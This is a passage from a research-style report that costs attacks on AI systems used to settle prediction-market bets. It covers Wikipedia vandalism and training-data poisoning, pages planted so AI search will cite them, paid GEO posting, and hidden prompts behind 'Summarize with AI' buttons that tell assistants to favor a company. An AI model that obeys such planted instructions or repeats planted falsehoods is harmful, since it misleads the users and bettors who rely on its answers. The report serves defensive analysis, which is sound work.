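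Even without these gaps, the cases couldn't show how spending grows with the prize, because they differ in source as well as in the money at stake. The two Paris spikes are the closest to a fair comparison because they involved the same sensor, nine days apart. But two days aren't enough to establish a pattern, reports of the first day's winnings conflict, and nobody knows what the tampering cost on either day.

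The research on Bitcoin contracts avoided much of this problem by examining about 16,000 of them, whether or not anyone had complained. Researchers could do something similar for the weather. They could compare the daily high at every station that settles bets with the highs at neighboring stations over several years, and check whether isolated spikes became more common as betting grew, especially on days when a small rise would have changed who got paid.

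## Costing an attack on Wikipedia

Almost anyone can edit Wikipedia for free, whereas only a few people can change the Institute for the Study of War's map or get close to an airport thermometer. The hard part is keeping a false edit in place until the AI system reads the article, because otherwise the edit earns nothing.

Vandalism on Wikipedia can spread to other services even if it stays up only a short time. In November 2018, a vandal replaced the main picture in the article on Donald Trump with an obscene one, and Apple's assistant Siri briefly showed it to people who asked about him. Google's search page once listed Nazism among the ideologies of the California Republican Party because it, too, had drawn on a vandalized Wikipedia article. Nobody had broken into Siri or Google in either case.

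### How volunteers and software catch bad edits

Wikipedia keeps every version of an article in a public history, so undoing an edit takes a few clicks. Editors call this a revert. The English edition has several layers of defense:

1. **Filters.** Software compares each edit with a list of rules and can stop or flag the ones that match, such as edits containing common obscenities.
2. **ClueBot NG.** This program, which two volunteers created in 2010, uses machine learning to judge whether an edit is vandalism and reverts the likely cases without waiting for a person.
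3. **Patrollers.** Some editors monitor a running list of recent changes. Others keep watchlists of articles they care about.
4. **Page protection.** Administrators can restrict who edits an article. Semi-protection requires an account at least four days old with ten edits. A stricter level requires 30 days and 500 edits, and full protection leaves editing to administrators.
5. **Investigations.** Volunteers look for sockpuppets, which are accounts that one person secretly runs while posing as several people, and administrators block them. Mantzarlis (2026), in *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia*, recommends the public records of these investigations to journalists as a source of leads.

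Wikipedia usually protects an article after trouble has started and somebody has requested protection. Articles on celebrities, elections and breaking news therefore tend to be the best guarded, while an article on a small reservoir may have nobody watching it. Big bets mostly concern famous subjects, which gives them some protection, but a large bet can still depend on an obscure page, as the Myrnohrad bet depended on one street intersection.

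### How long vandalism lasts

Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues (2007) published the first large measurement of damage to Wikipedia in *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia*. They searched 58 million article versions from September 2002 to October 2006 for reverts whose comments suggested that an editor was repairing damage. They found about 2.1 million incidents and estimated how many people had viewed each damaged page before the repair.

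Editors repaired 42% of the incidents within about one view. Another 11% lasted beyond 100 views, and 0.06%, or 1,260 incidents, lasted beyond 10,000. A typical view had a 0.37% chance of showing a damaged article over the whole period, and a 0.67% chance in the final month.

An AI system that opened a random article at a random moment would have faced similar odds, but an attacker picks both the article and the moment. Heavy traffic doesn't guarantee protection. In early 2006, somebody deleted the entire text of the article "Message," and it stayed blank for 35 hours and about 120,000 views. People edited this popular page only about once every 19 days, and Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between an article's view and edit rates.

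Three judges also classified 308 of the damaging incidents by type. At least two judges saw nonsense in 53%, offensive material in 28% and misinformation in 20%, with some overlap. Misinformation was especially hard to agree on, even though the judges were looking for damage and had time to check the facts. At least two judges saw it in 62 incidents, and only one did in another 64.

ClueBot NG, a later bot that reverts vandalism, went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks each time. *When the Levee Breaks* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2013) found that bad edits took nearly twice as long to revert during the outages. Human editors did eventually undo the edits the bot would have caught, which is reassuring for an encyclopedia. But the delay is enough for an attacker whose bet settles in an hour, because the edit only has to last until then.

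More recently, Carlini and colleagues (2023) examined all edits to the English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022 in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. About half of reverts came within five minutes of the edit they undid. Roughly 35% took more than half an hour, 32% more than an hour, and 10% more than a day. These times are probably a little too short, because the researchers assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it.

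The evidence since then is mostly anecdotal. In September 2025, vandals edited the article on a Filipino lawmaker in the news over alleged corruption, changing his surname to a pun on "corrupt." Editors restored the article two hours after someone noticed. Even crude vandalism of an article about someone in the news can last longer than the few minutes an AI system needs to read the page.

### Hoaxes that survive the first day

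When editors delete an entire article about something that never existed, they leave a clear record, so researchers can find it more easily than a false sentence in a real article, which is hard to find later. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016), in *Disinformation on the Web*, collected 21,218 such hoax articles. Since 2007, trusted editors have checked new articles, 80% of them within an hour of publication. The researchers timed each hoax from that check until somebody flagged it.

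Editors flagged 90% of the hoaxes within an hour of the check and 92% within a day, but only 94% within a week and 96% within a month. One in a hundred lasted more than a year. A hoax that survived its first day had a 90% chance of surviving another day, a 50% chance of surviving another month and an 18% chance of surviving another year. After the first check, discovery depends mostly on someone knowledgeable happening to read the article.

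A hoax article about an invented war, the Bicholim conflict, held Wikipedia's "good article" award for about five years before editors exposed it in 2012. In total, 24 hoaxes drew more than 10,000 views each.

Kumar and colleagues compared hoaxes that lasted at least a month and had regular readers with hoaxes that failed the first check:

- The successful ones looked like ordinary Wikipedia articles. They had a median of 11 links to other articles, close to the 12 in genuine articles, while the failed ones had none.
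- They were also long, with a median of 134 words against 71 for genuine articles.
- Their creators were less obviously new. About 60% of failed hoaxes came from accounts less than an hour old, compared with 25% of successful hoaxes and 3% of genuine articles.

People who saw a hoax beside a genuine article, and could not look anything up, picked out the hoax 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A program scored 86% on the same pairs. The researchers think people trusted neat formatting too much, while the program also used the creator's editing record and mentions of the subject in other articles. An AI judge that sees only a page's text is in much the same position as the people in this test.

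### Machine-written articles

Neat formatting used to take some effort, but a language model can now produce it in seconds, so the hoax figures from 2016 probably overstate the cost of a convincing fake today.

Machine-written text was already common two years ago. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, covered a study which estimated that 4.36% of 2,909 English articles created in August 2024 contained significant AI-generated content. The researchers had set their detectors to flag no more than 1% of articles written before AI writing models were available, so a minority of those cases may be false alarms. Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains students and academics to edit, ran a detector on its participants' writing. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025, of which 314 concerned live articles. Most of this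 text presumably came from people who wanted to save time and did not intend to deceive.

In August 2025, the English Wikipedia's editors adopted a policy for quickly deleting suspected machine-written articles. In March 2026, they banned contributors from using language models to write or rewrite article content, except to polish their own prose or to translate. Since September 2026, the site has warned users who paste in text that shows signs of coming from a chatbot. These measures are aimed at careless contributors and will be less effective against someone paid to get a falsehood into an article.

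Wikipedia may also be losing some of its readers, who are the last check on its errors. Someone who reads an AI summary instead of the article won't correct a mistake in the article. The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs the site, recorded an 8% fall in visitors in 2025 and attributed it to AI and social media. Mantzarlis still counts more than 3.5 billion visits in August 2026.

### Paid editors

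The best-known paid campaign is Orangemoody, named after the first account investigators identified. In August 2015, volunteers blocked 381 linked accounts and deleted 210 articles, mostly about businesses, business people and artists. The group approached people whose drafts Wikipedia's reviewers had rejected and charged them to publish an article. It later asked for about $30 a month to protect the article from deletion.

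If the subjects of all 210 articles had paid that monthly charge, they would have paid $6,300 a month, or about $76,000 a year, on top of the fees for publication. Somebody was willing to run hundreds of accounts for roughly that much money, and a single successful bet on a false verdict could pay more.

Public relations firms now have another reason to care what Wikipedia's articles contain. Torossian (2026), in *Wikipedia Decides Your AI Brand*, tells readers of a trade site that Wikipedia is "a crucial AI citation source" and that most companies' entries are thin or outdated. This is the industry's view, not a measurement. How often an AI system relies on Wikipedia depends on the model and the question. A platform can measure this for its own bets by logging the pages its model opens.

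The vandalism figures are a poor guide to what a paid editor could achieve. Most vandals want a laugh or a reaction, so they write things that people notice. A paid editor tries to avoid attention, has time to build a respectable account, and can come back to argue if somebody objects. The figures also leave out damage that nobody found, such as a believable wrong number.

A patient attacker still risks being caught, because every edit stays in the public history under the account's name, and investigators can use one exposed account to find others. Traders on the other side of the bet may also check the article if they know which page the model will read.

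### Edits that outlast their own correction

A quick revert doesn't help if somebody has already copied the page. In 2005, a false claim that the journalist John Seigenthaler had been involved in the Kennedy assassinations stayed on Wikipedia for about four months, and then for another three weeks on websites that reused its articles.

Carlini and colleagues studied a more systematic version of this problem. Wikipedia forbids automated crawling of its live site, so AI developers who want its text for training download complete copies, which Wikimedia publishes on a regular schedule. Each copy captures an article at one moment, so an edit present then stays in the copy even if an editor reverts it a minute later.

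The researchers made no edits themselves. They used data on how predictable the copying was and how long reverts took to estimate that an attacker could have placed false text in 6.5% of English articles in a single copy. In 35 other languages, the estimates ran from about 1% to 25%, with a median of 8.2%. Nobody could do this on such a scale, because Wikipedia limits how fast people can edit and blocks abusers, but an attacker with money on one question would need to change only one article.

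Getting false text into a copy also doesn't guarantee that a language model will repeat it. The researchers tested poisoned data on image models, but did not train a language model on altered Wikipedia articles. Language models are trained on far more than Wikipedia, so one false sentence may have little effect. Hall, who describes training-data attacks as "costly and uncertain", may be right about the uncertainty but wrong about the cost, since planting the text looks cheap.

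Carlini and colleagues suggested that Wikimedia copy articles in a random order, so that nobody could predict when a given article would be copied. They also suggested holding each copy for a day and applying trusted editors' corrections before releasing it. By their figures, editors revert 50% of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would leave a fifth as many in the copy. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out, but Wikimedia does not appear to have announced a fix since.

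Many AI systems now look up Wikipedia pages when they need them, and Wikimedia has been offering AI companies paid access to its data. A model settling a bet on last week's events has to look them up, because its training ended before they happened. Live lookups make the scheduled copies less important for AI verdicts but don't remove the timing problem. If a contract specifies that the model will read a certain article at 6 p.m. on Friday, the model is in effect copying one page at a publicly known time.

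### The Irish judges

A false edit that survives still has to influence the decision. The best evidence that Wikipedia can influence high-stakes decisions comes from an experiment on judges, who have professional training and access to better sources.

At the start of 2019, only nine decisions of the Irish Supreme Court had Wikipedia articles. For *Trial by Internet* (2022), Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues had law students and lecturers write articles on 154 more. They paired similar decisions from the same year and area of law, published one article from each pair at random, and kept the other 77 offline. They tracked how often later judgments cited each decision.

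A Wikipedia article raised citations of a decision by 0.064 a month, or 39% of the earlier average. A decision that judges had been citing about twice a year therefore gained roughly three extra citations every four years. MIT News' *Study finds Wikipedia influences judicial behavior* put the increase at "more than 20 percent" that same summer. *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the paper, gives no percentage in its abstract. Given these differences, the size of the effect is less well established than its direction.

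Several details suggest that judges or their clerks were reading the articles themselves:

- Almost the whole increase came from the High Court, where caseloads are heaviest. There was no clear effect in the two courts above it.
- Citations that followed or approved a decision went up, while citations that rejected or distinguished it did not. If only the lawyers had been using Wikipedia, both kinds should have risen, because lawyers on each side would have found cases there and the judge would have had to answer them all.
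- The wording of judgments moved closer to the wording of the articles, even after the researchers removed direct quotations from the court.

The articles were accurate, and the researchers measured citations rather than whether the articles changed who won, so the experiment doesn't show that a lie on Wikipedia would fool a judge. But the judges had no way to know who had written the articles or why, and some relied on them anyway. Brian Flanagan, one of the researchers, warned in MIT News that adversaries could exploit this.

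An AI judge may be more or less careful than a busy High Court judge, depending on the model and its instructions. If its prompt names Wikipedia as the authority, it will probably not check other sources.

### From survival time to the chance of a false verdict

Let S(t) be the chance that a false edit is still in the article t minutes after somebody makes it, and let q be the chance that the model accepts the falsehood if it reads it. The chance of a false verdict is then

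S(t) × q

Suppose an attacker spends $1,000 on shares priced at 5 cents, which will pay $20,000 in total if the false verdict stands. This example uses an invented figure of 50% for q and takes S(t) from the revert times for 2021 and 2022.

| Time between the edit and the reading | Edit still there | Chance of a false verdict | Average profit before paying the editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% | 25% | $4,000 |
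| 30 minutes | 35% | 17.5% | $2,500 |
| 1 hour | 32% | 16% | $2,200 |
| 1 day | 10% | 5% | $0 |

Keeping secret when the model will read the page helps, but only moderately. An attacker who knows the time can schedule the edit to get the odds in the top row. Otherwise, the attacker has to make the edit early and hope that it lasts. If the model reads the page between an hour and a day after the edit, the chance of a false verdict is between 5% and 16%.

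A careful paid editor would do better than the table suggests. Suppose that, for $3,000, the editor has a 60% chance of keeping a believable falsehood in place for as long as necessary. The chance of a false verdict is then 30%. On the $20,000 bet, the attacker would collect $6,000 on average, which leaves $2,000 after paying $1,000 for the shares and $3,000 for the editor. If the bet pays $200,000, the shares still cost 5 cents each and the editor's fee stays the same, the average profit is $47,000. With a payout of $5,000, the attacker would lose $1,750 on average.

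### Reading a stable revision

A platform could tell its model to ignore recent edits. The simplest way is to have the model read the article as it stood 24 hours earlier, but this fails because the attacker can make the edit a day sooner. Even if an editor reverts it five minutes later, the version the model reads will still contain the falsehood.

A better rule is to accept only text that has stayed in the article for at least 24 hours. A false edit has to survive a full day, which moves the attacker from the top row of the table to the bottom one. With shares at 5 cents and a 5% chance of success, the attacker on average just recovers the price of the shares, before counting the cost of the edit. A larger bet doesn't help, because the cost of the shares rises in proportion to the payout. But if the shares cost 1 cent, the same 5% chance would return an average of five times the money spent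 on them. The rule also does little to deter a company that wants a favorable AI answer and has no shares to buy.

Waiting much longer than a day brings smaller gains. Among the hoaxes, 8% were still unflagged a day after the first check and 4% after a month, so waiting a month instead of a day would only have halved the number that got through. The longer wait might help even less against the careful paid editor.

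The rule also delays true information. If an editor adds an election result this morning, the model can't use it until tomorrow. Busy articles change many times a day, so the model or the software around it has to track how long each sentence has been there, not how long the page has gone unedited. Someone could also restart the waiting period for a true sentence by deleting it for a few minutes, so the rule would have to tolerate short gaps.

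When a bet depends on a fact settled before trading opened, the contract can name one revision of the Wikipedia article. Every revision has a permanent address, so traders can check it before they buy. A bet on whether a runner will break a record could take the existing record from a named revision, and no later edit could change that part of the verdict. The runner's new time would still have to come from another source.

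## Costing an attack on search results and AI retrieval

When the rules of a bet don't name a source, the AI system that settles it has to search the web. An attacker can then publish their own page and try to get the system to read it, without having to change anyone else's page or stop a Wikipedia edit from being reverted.

Sellers of counterfeit handbags and unlicensed pills were manipulating search results long before AI systems read them. They published misleading pages and pushed them up Google's rankings to attract customers, a practice known as search spam. Researchers have measured what this trade earned and identified what hurt it.

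### What search spam earned

*Search + Seizure* (Wang, Der and colleagues, 2014) tracked sellers of counterfeit luxury goods in Google's results for eight months from November 2013. The sellers relied on doorway pages, which show search engines text that ranks well but send human visitors to a shop. Most doorways were on hacked websites and benefited from those sites' reputations. The study counted about 27,000 doorways leading to 7,484 shops. For the five most heavily spammed brands, 31% to 42% of the top 100 results were at times misleading.

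A fake of a $2,400 handbag sold for about $250 and could cost as little as $20 to make. One counterfeit Chanel shop had about 93,500 visits in July and August 2014, according to its records, and researchers estimated one sale per 151 visits. If every customer bought a $250 bag, each visit would have earned the shop about $1.50 after manufacturing costs, or about $140,000 over the two months, before shipping, card fees and marketing. The true figure may be lower, because the researchers inferred sales from order numbers, which give only an upper limit.

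Most of the shop's doorway sites could fail without ruining the business. It used 174 of them. If all its visitors came through these sites, each one brought in about 540 visits on average, worth roughly $820. At an invented setup cost of $20 per site, the campaign would break even if one site in 40 did that well and the rest attracted nobody.

Many spammers sold nothing themselves and instead earned commissions from online shops, typically 30% to 50% of each sale. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced nearly a billion links in spam email to the businesses that profited from them, and the same business model supported search spam. With a 40% commission on a $100 order and the Chanel shop's rate of sales per visitor, each visitor would be worth about 26 cents to the spammer. Spammers could live on that because domain names cost less than $1 each in bulk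 and hosting from companies that resist takedown requests started at $30 a month.

### Which countermeasures cut profits

Orders at the counterfeit shops rose and fell with the number of spam results in Google. One large campaign nearly vanished from the top 100 results in December 2013. Its orders soon dropped, and its shops stopped processing purchases. Wang and colleagues couldn't tell whether Google had demoted the pages or the campaign had stopped promoting them, but losing visibility clearly hurt sales. Losing only the best positions may not be enough to reduce orders. Another campaign had almost nothing in the top 10 for most of March 2014, but it had hundreds of results further down, and its orders held steady.

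Google's other response, a label warning that a site might be hacked, appeared on only 2.5% of the spam results. On doorways that got a label, it took between 13 and 32 days on average to appear, which left spammers plenty of time to make sales.

Brand owners went to court and seized almost 40,000 of the shops' domain names in about two years, but the seizures reached only 3.9% of the shops in the study. A seizure cost 50 to 100 times as much as registering a new name. The spammers also kept spare addresses ready and redirected visitors to them from 187 of the 290 seized shops, on average within one or two weeks and in one case within a day.

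Sellers had a much harder time replacing the banks that handled their payments. Levchenko and colleagues placed test orders and found that three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods advertised in the spam they studied. A seller can get a new domain name in minutes, but opening an account to accept credit cards takes days or weeks. Over the next four months, many sellers changed banks, but only one bank was new to the researchers' list. The researchers proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to these banks. They had not tested this, but it plausibly would have worked because so few new banks appeared.

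Removing planted pages one at a time is therefore unlikely to work for a betting platform, since pages are the cheapest thing for an attacker to replace. But the platform controls the payout, an advantage Google lacked. That control doesn't help against a mattress company that wants a better AI recommendation, because the company's customers pay it directly.

### One reader instead of thousands

A search spammer who earns $1.50 per visitor needs thousands of visitors, while an attacker trying to corrupt an AI verdict needs to mislead one system once. If the false verdict pays $20,000, it is worth as much as about 13,000 visits to the handbag shop, so the attacker can justify putting far more work into one page than any spammer would.

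An attacker trying to influence a bet may also face weaker competition. A spam page about Louis Vuitton has to outrank the company itself, newspapers, honest shops and other spammers. But a bet can depend on a question that almost nobody has written about, so a false page may have nothing to outrank. Researchers call such a gap a data void.

Some gaps last only a few hours. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the November 2017 mass shooting in Sutherland Springs, Texas. People published false claims blaming left-wing groups before any official information was available, and searches for the town's name returned those claims. A platform that settles a bet within hours of an event runs its model's searches at the worst time, even if a week later the event will be among the best documented of the year.

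Someone looking at search results can see when they consist of two blogs and a forum. An AI system's answer can hide its sources, so a trader who sees only a confident "Yes" may not know that it is based on a single, recently published page.

### The hot dog champion

In February 2026, the BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain showed how little work it can take to manipulate AI answers. Lily Ray, a search specialist, had told him that companies were doing this by publishing articles on their own websites, so he decided to try it with something silly.

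Germain spent about 20 minutes on a page titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" for his personal website. He ranked himself first, for eating 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, a contest that doesn't exist. The rest of the list mixed invented reporters with real ones who had given permission.

Within 24 hours, Google's AI tools and ChatGPT were presenting this as fact. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews summaries above its search results repeated his text almost word for word. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, possibly because it treated the page as unreliable or did not retrieve it.

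The answers later changed. When Gizmodo asked Google which tech journalists could eat the most hot dogs, the AI Overview said that none were known for it. After more questions, it described a case of misinformation involving a reporter it wouldn't name. ChatGPT first gave a made-up ranking of well-known reporters. When pressed for real information, it mentioned Germain's claim, dismissed it as not real reporting, and linked to his page.

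It isn't clear how much of this was a repair. Germain said both companies told him they knew about the problem and were working on it. But his BBC article and the coverage that followed had filled the gap with pages explaining the joke, so the systems would probably have given better answers even if the companies had changed nothing.

Germain also tested a page about traffic police who were brilliant at hula-hooping, which attracted much less attention. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the interviewer searched for it during their conversation, and Google's AI Overview still described the invented officers as real.

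Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, tried to copy the attack by publishing a page in which she had won a later hot dog contest, but the AI system she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. He told Scientific American that the main reason was probably the number of pages that already mentioned him, including the BBC article that debunked his own claim. If he is right, a planted page can fail because earlier pages name someone else, even when those pages are no more truthful.

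### Planted pages on live AI systems

Guerra and colleagues ran a more systematic test than the small hot dog experiment. They invented 56 harmless claims, such as that small aircraft are always red, checked that almost nothing online already covered them, and published one page about each. They then questioned ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro, using neutral, enthusiastic and skeptical wording.

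The planted page appeared in 31% of the answers, nearly always as a cited source. The rate was 42.3% for pages on websites that search engines had already indexed. Since 41 of the 56 pages were on such sites, the two figures imply that the other 15, on new sites that nobody had submitted to a search engine, almost never appeared. Getting a false page found takes more effort than writing it, unless the attacker can put it on a site that search engines already index.

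Only 26.8% of the answers that used or cited the planted material included a warning. The results rule out a large benefit from asking skeptically, such as halving the attack's odds of success, but not a small one. The choice among the three models also made no large difference.

One of the invented claims was about the Epstein files, which news organizations had covered heavily. The page making that claim appeared in only 11.1% of answers. This is a single case, but it is consistent with accurate pages crowding out false ones.

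These tests favored the attacker in one respect. The questions repeated the invented term or claim, as if the person asking had already heard a rumor, and a search for an invented term leads straight to the planted page. On a betting platform, the market's creator writes the question, so a dishonest creator could choose wording that leads to such a page. An honest creator would usually use ordinary words, which bring up more sources.

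For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) posted 27 articles on nine public sites that AI systems often cite, rather than on their own websites. The articles covered three subjects: a concept the researchers had made up, an opinion on a question people already debated, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or figures so the researchers could tell when an answer had drawn on it. They questioned ten AI search systems for seven days in April 2026.

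Of 1,004 answers, 17.5% cited a planted article and 7.5% repeated one of its distinctive details. Of the 176 answers that cited a planted article, 129 were about the invented concept.

| Subject | Systems that cited an article, out of 10 | Later answers citing an article | Later answers repeating its details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 63% | 32% |
| Opinion on a debated question | 3 | 19% | 4% |
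| Invented product | 3 | 36% | 5% |

The last two columns count only answers given from the day a system first cited an article, so they overstate the chances of an attacker who may never be cited. The difference between the subjects is still large. People had already written a lot about the debated question, and the planted articles hardly affected the answers.

The product result is more surprising, since nobody else had written about that product either. The systems often cited the article but seldom repeated its details, perhaps because questions about which product to buy also bring up pages on real alternatives.

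For the invented concept, once a system had cited an article, Grok cited one in 94% of answers and ChatGPT in 35%. Perplexity cited one in 37% but never repeated the planted details, and DeepSeek never cited any. Each figure comes from at most 35 answers, so the percentages are rough. Neither this experiment nor the one by Guerra and colleagues included Claude, so its good result with the hot dogs is still a single observation.

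### Why more pages may not help

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues compared matching articles on sites that AI systems cite often and sites they seldom cite. More than 20 articles on a seldom-cited site had less effect than one article on an often-cited site. A blog the researchers hosted themselves went uncited for a week even after 40 posts.

Germain's personal website worked within a day, but it already existed and belonged to a reporter with a public profile, whereas an experimental blog starts with no reputation. Both cases fit the results from Guerra and colleagues, in which established sites did well and unknown ones failed.

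If the first well-placed page produces most of the effect, an attack takes a small and nearly fixed amount of effort. Of the 22 publishing sites that Liu and colleagues tried to use, 15 had low or medium obstacles to opening an account and posting as a new user. On 18 of the 22, articles went up within minutes or with no visible review.

AI systems also draw heavily on a small number of sites. Across the ten systems, each system's top 20 websites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. A betting platform could count citations in the same way for the model it plans to use, identify which of the leading sites let anyone post, and tell the model to disregard those sites. This would also exclude some honest pages, especially on obscure subjects, where a hobbyist's post may be the best evidence available.

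The favored sites vary from system to system. Because Hall's proposal requires the platform to announce the exact model before trading opens, an attacker would know which sites to target.

### Laboratory experiments

Laboratory results tend to be more alarming. *SCI-Defense* (2026) covers 1,152 attempts to make a language model rank a product higher by adding persuasive text to its description. In one, the text for a valve hose imitated a satisfied customer comparing the options and criticizing rival brands. The promoted products reached the top three in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the added text.

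In 2025, Nestaas and colleagues tested whether manipulated text could get commercial AI systems to recommend a camera that didn't exist. The text raised the share of answers recommending the camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) calls this the strongest published demonstration across multiple systems, but notes that the researchers controlled the pages and that the products have since changed.

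The survey's main objection is that much of this research hands the manipulated page to the model, so the page never has to compete for a place in the search results. One team always gave the model the same ten products and put the promoted one last. That shows how a model chooses among pages it already has, but not whether it would have found the page. If a live system found a planted page 20% of the time, a hypothetical figure, and the page then succeeded as often as in the valve hose study, the attack would work only about 11% of the time.

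*GEO-Bench* (2026) warns that part of a reported gain may also come from the test set-up, because language models are sensitive to the wording of the request and the order in which the options appear.

Laboratory figures are a better guide when a bet's rules give the model a fixed list of pages. An attacker who controls or can edit one of those pages doesn't need it to rank in search results, so the 57% is more relevant than the 11%.

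Studies differ on how easily a defender could spot such text. *SCI-Defense* found that ordinary safety filters don't flag glowing product descriptions, and that filters for garbled text miss fluent prose. *GEO-Bench* found that an AI judge could distinguish unaltered text from the output of every method that produced a meaningful gain. These findings can both be true, because a judge looking for promotional writing will catch things that a filter for dangerous content misses. But a planted page about a bet can state a wrong date in a neutral tone, with no promotional wording to detect.

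Guerra and colleagues analyzed about 5,000 pages that ChatGPT had or hadn't retrieved when answering difficult questions. Pages crammed with search terms, an old spam trick, were less likely to be retrieved, while pages that looked like evidence were more likely to be. This should make AI answers less vulnerable to clumsy spam, but not to careful forgeries, which also look like evidence.

### Paying for a place in AI answers

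Generative engine optimization, or GEO, is work to make AI answers mention or favor a client. Much of it is honest work, such as publishing clear, accurate product information, but some services come close to selling planted pages.

Liu and colleagues paid a vendor $14 to promote a research topic they had made up. The vendor published 13 posts on five public sites within 28 minutes, at about $1.08 a post. Within an hour, one AI search system cited a post and repeated details that had been absent from every answer before the purchase. This was a single purchase on an invented topic, where planted pages work best. It shows that the service exists and can be very cheap, but not what most clients pay or how often they get what they want.

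The researchers also found that GEO companies advertise services such as monitoring AI answers, writing articles and coordinating posts across several sites. Some commercial tools also generate artificial engagement to make a post look popular, which may break the sites' rules.

Microsoft (2026) reported a more deceptive practice in February. Some companies put a "Summarize with AI" button on their web pages that, when clicked, opens the visitor's AI assistant with a prefilled request. The request asks for a summary, but it also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. If the assistant stores that instruction, it may favor the company in later conversations.

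Microsoft found more than 50 such hidden instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries. PYMNTS's *How Hidden Prompts Are Influencing Enterprise AI Systems* gives the observation period as 60 days. Free tools for creating the buttons were available, so the technique costs a company almost nothing. Microsoft's figure counts attempts, not how often the assistants followed the instructions. An AI oracle that starts each verdict with an empty memory should be immune, but a market creator who settles bets through a personal account with stored memories might not be.

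Germain found that a brand of cannabis gummies had got AI tools to repeat the false claim that its products have no side effects. AI tools also based their answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies selling gold for retirement accounts on press releases from the companies they recommended.

Google has since rewritten its spam policies to explicitly mention attempts to manipulate AI answers. eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown* reports that the company calls this a clarification of rules it already enforced. Losing visibility hurt the counterfeiters more than labels or seizures did, so enforcement could matter a great deal to a clinic or a mattress company. It will matter much less to someone who publishes one page to win a bet and has no further use for it.

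### Whether valuable customers attract more manipulation

If the money at stake drives manipulation, companies should spend more on it where each customer is more profitable. The known cases seem to fit. PYMNTS lists health, finance, legal services and software among the industries Microsoft identified, and a single client can be worth thousands of dollars in any of them.

This is weak evidence, though. The 31 companies were spread across 14 industries, about two per industry on average, which hardly suggests a concentration in the most profitable ones. Journalists also look for examples in health and finance because false answers there do the most harm. No one reported what the companies in these cases spent.

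The counterfeit trade allows a better comparison, because Wang and colleagues tracked 16 brands and product types in the same way. A Louis Vuitton bag costs far more than a pair of Ugg boots, yet spam peaked at nearly the same level for both, at 37% and 38% of the top 100 results. For watches, some of which are very expensive, spam never exceeded about 7%. The price of the genuine product is evidently a poor guide to how much spam it attracts. A counterfeiter cares about the profit on the fake, how many people search for it and how hard it is to rank, and these may well have favored the boots. The researchers measured spam results rather than spending, so their data can't settle the question either.

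### What planted pages would cost a bettor

In the $20,000 bet from the Wikipedia example, the attacker spends $1,000 on shares at 5 cents. Suppose they also buy $14 worth of posts. The fraction of answers that repeated planted details in the experiment by Liu and colleagues is a rough guide to the chance of a false verdict. This estimate is generous to the attacker, because it assumes the system has already found the page, and because a model can mention a claim without accepting it.

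On a subject that nobody else has written about, the attack has a 32% chance of succeeding. The attacker collects about $6,400 on average, for a profit of about $5,400. If the posts cost $1,400 instead of $14, the profit would still be about $4,000. On a question that people already debate, the chance of success is 3.5%. The attacker then collects $700 on average and loses about $300.

The price of the posts barely affects either result, because nearly all the money at risk is in the shares. The high chance of failure protects the bet on the debated question. A platform that relies on open search should therefore worry less about the cost of planting a page than about how many genuine pages the model will find alongside it.

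For the same reason, cheap AI writing matters less than one might expect. Both research teams drafted their pages with ChatGPT and then checked or edited them. A language model saves an attacker perhaps a few hundred dollars in writers' fees, which is a large saving for someone who wants thousands of pages but a small one for someone who needs a single page and stands to win $20,000. Cheap text could matter more indirectly, by making it worthwhile to attack many bets that used to be too small to bother with.

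Better models should help when there are several sources to compare. A careful system that finds nine accounts of an election result and one contradictory blog post should favor the nine, and the wide differences among the ten systems suggest that design choices already matter. Comparing sources should protect most large bets, except those that settle before the coverage appears or depend on an obscure detail.

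A better model helps less in a data void. If the only page about a local council vote is false but plausible, even a model skilled at comparing sources can't find the truth, because it has no other source to compare. At most, it can recognize that one unknown page is not enough evidence, which protects the bettors only if the rules let it decline to give a verdict.

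## Testing whether more sources and more models help

If one unknown page is not enough evidence, a platform can consult several sources, or several AI models, and go with the majority. This works well against accidents, because two sources rarely fail by chance at the same time. But an attacker chooses which sources fail, and will pick the ones that are cheapest to manipulate.

### The cheapest majority

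In a made-up example, a bet depends on five websites with one vote each, and corrupting them would cost $1,000, $2,000, $5,000, $50,000 and $200,000. An attacker needs three votes, so they corrupt the three cheapest sites for $8,000. The most expensive site adds no protection. Even if it cost $200 million to corrupt, the attacker would still pay $8,000.

Adding sources can make the attack cheaper. With two more $1,000 websites, a majority is four out of seven, and the cheapest four cost $5,000 to corrupt. Adding two equally expensive sources would raise the total only if each cost more than $2,500 to corrupt. Removing the two cheapest websites works better here, because the attacker then needs two of the remaining three sources, which cost $55,000.

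A platform could also demand more than a simple majority before it pays out:

| Original sources that must agree | Cost of a false verdict | Cost of blocking a true verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| 4 of 5 | $58,000 | $3,000 |
| 5 of 5 | $258,000 | $1,000 |

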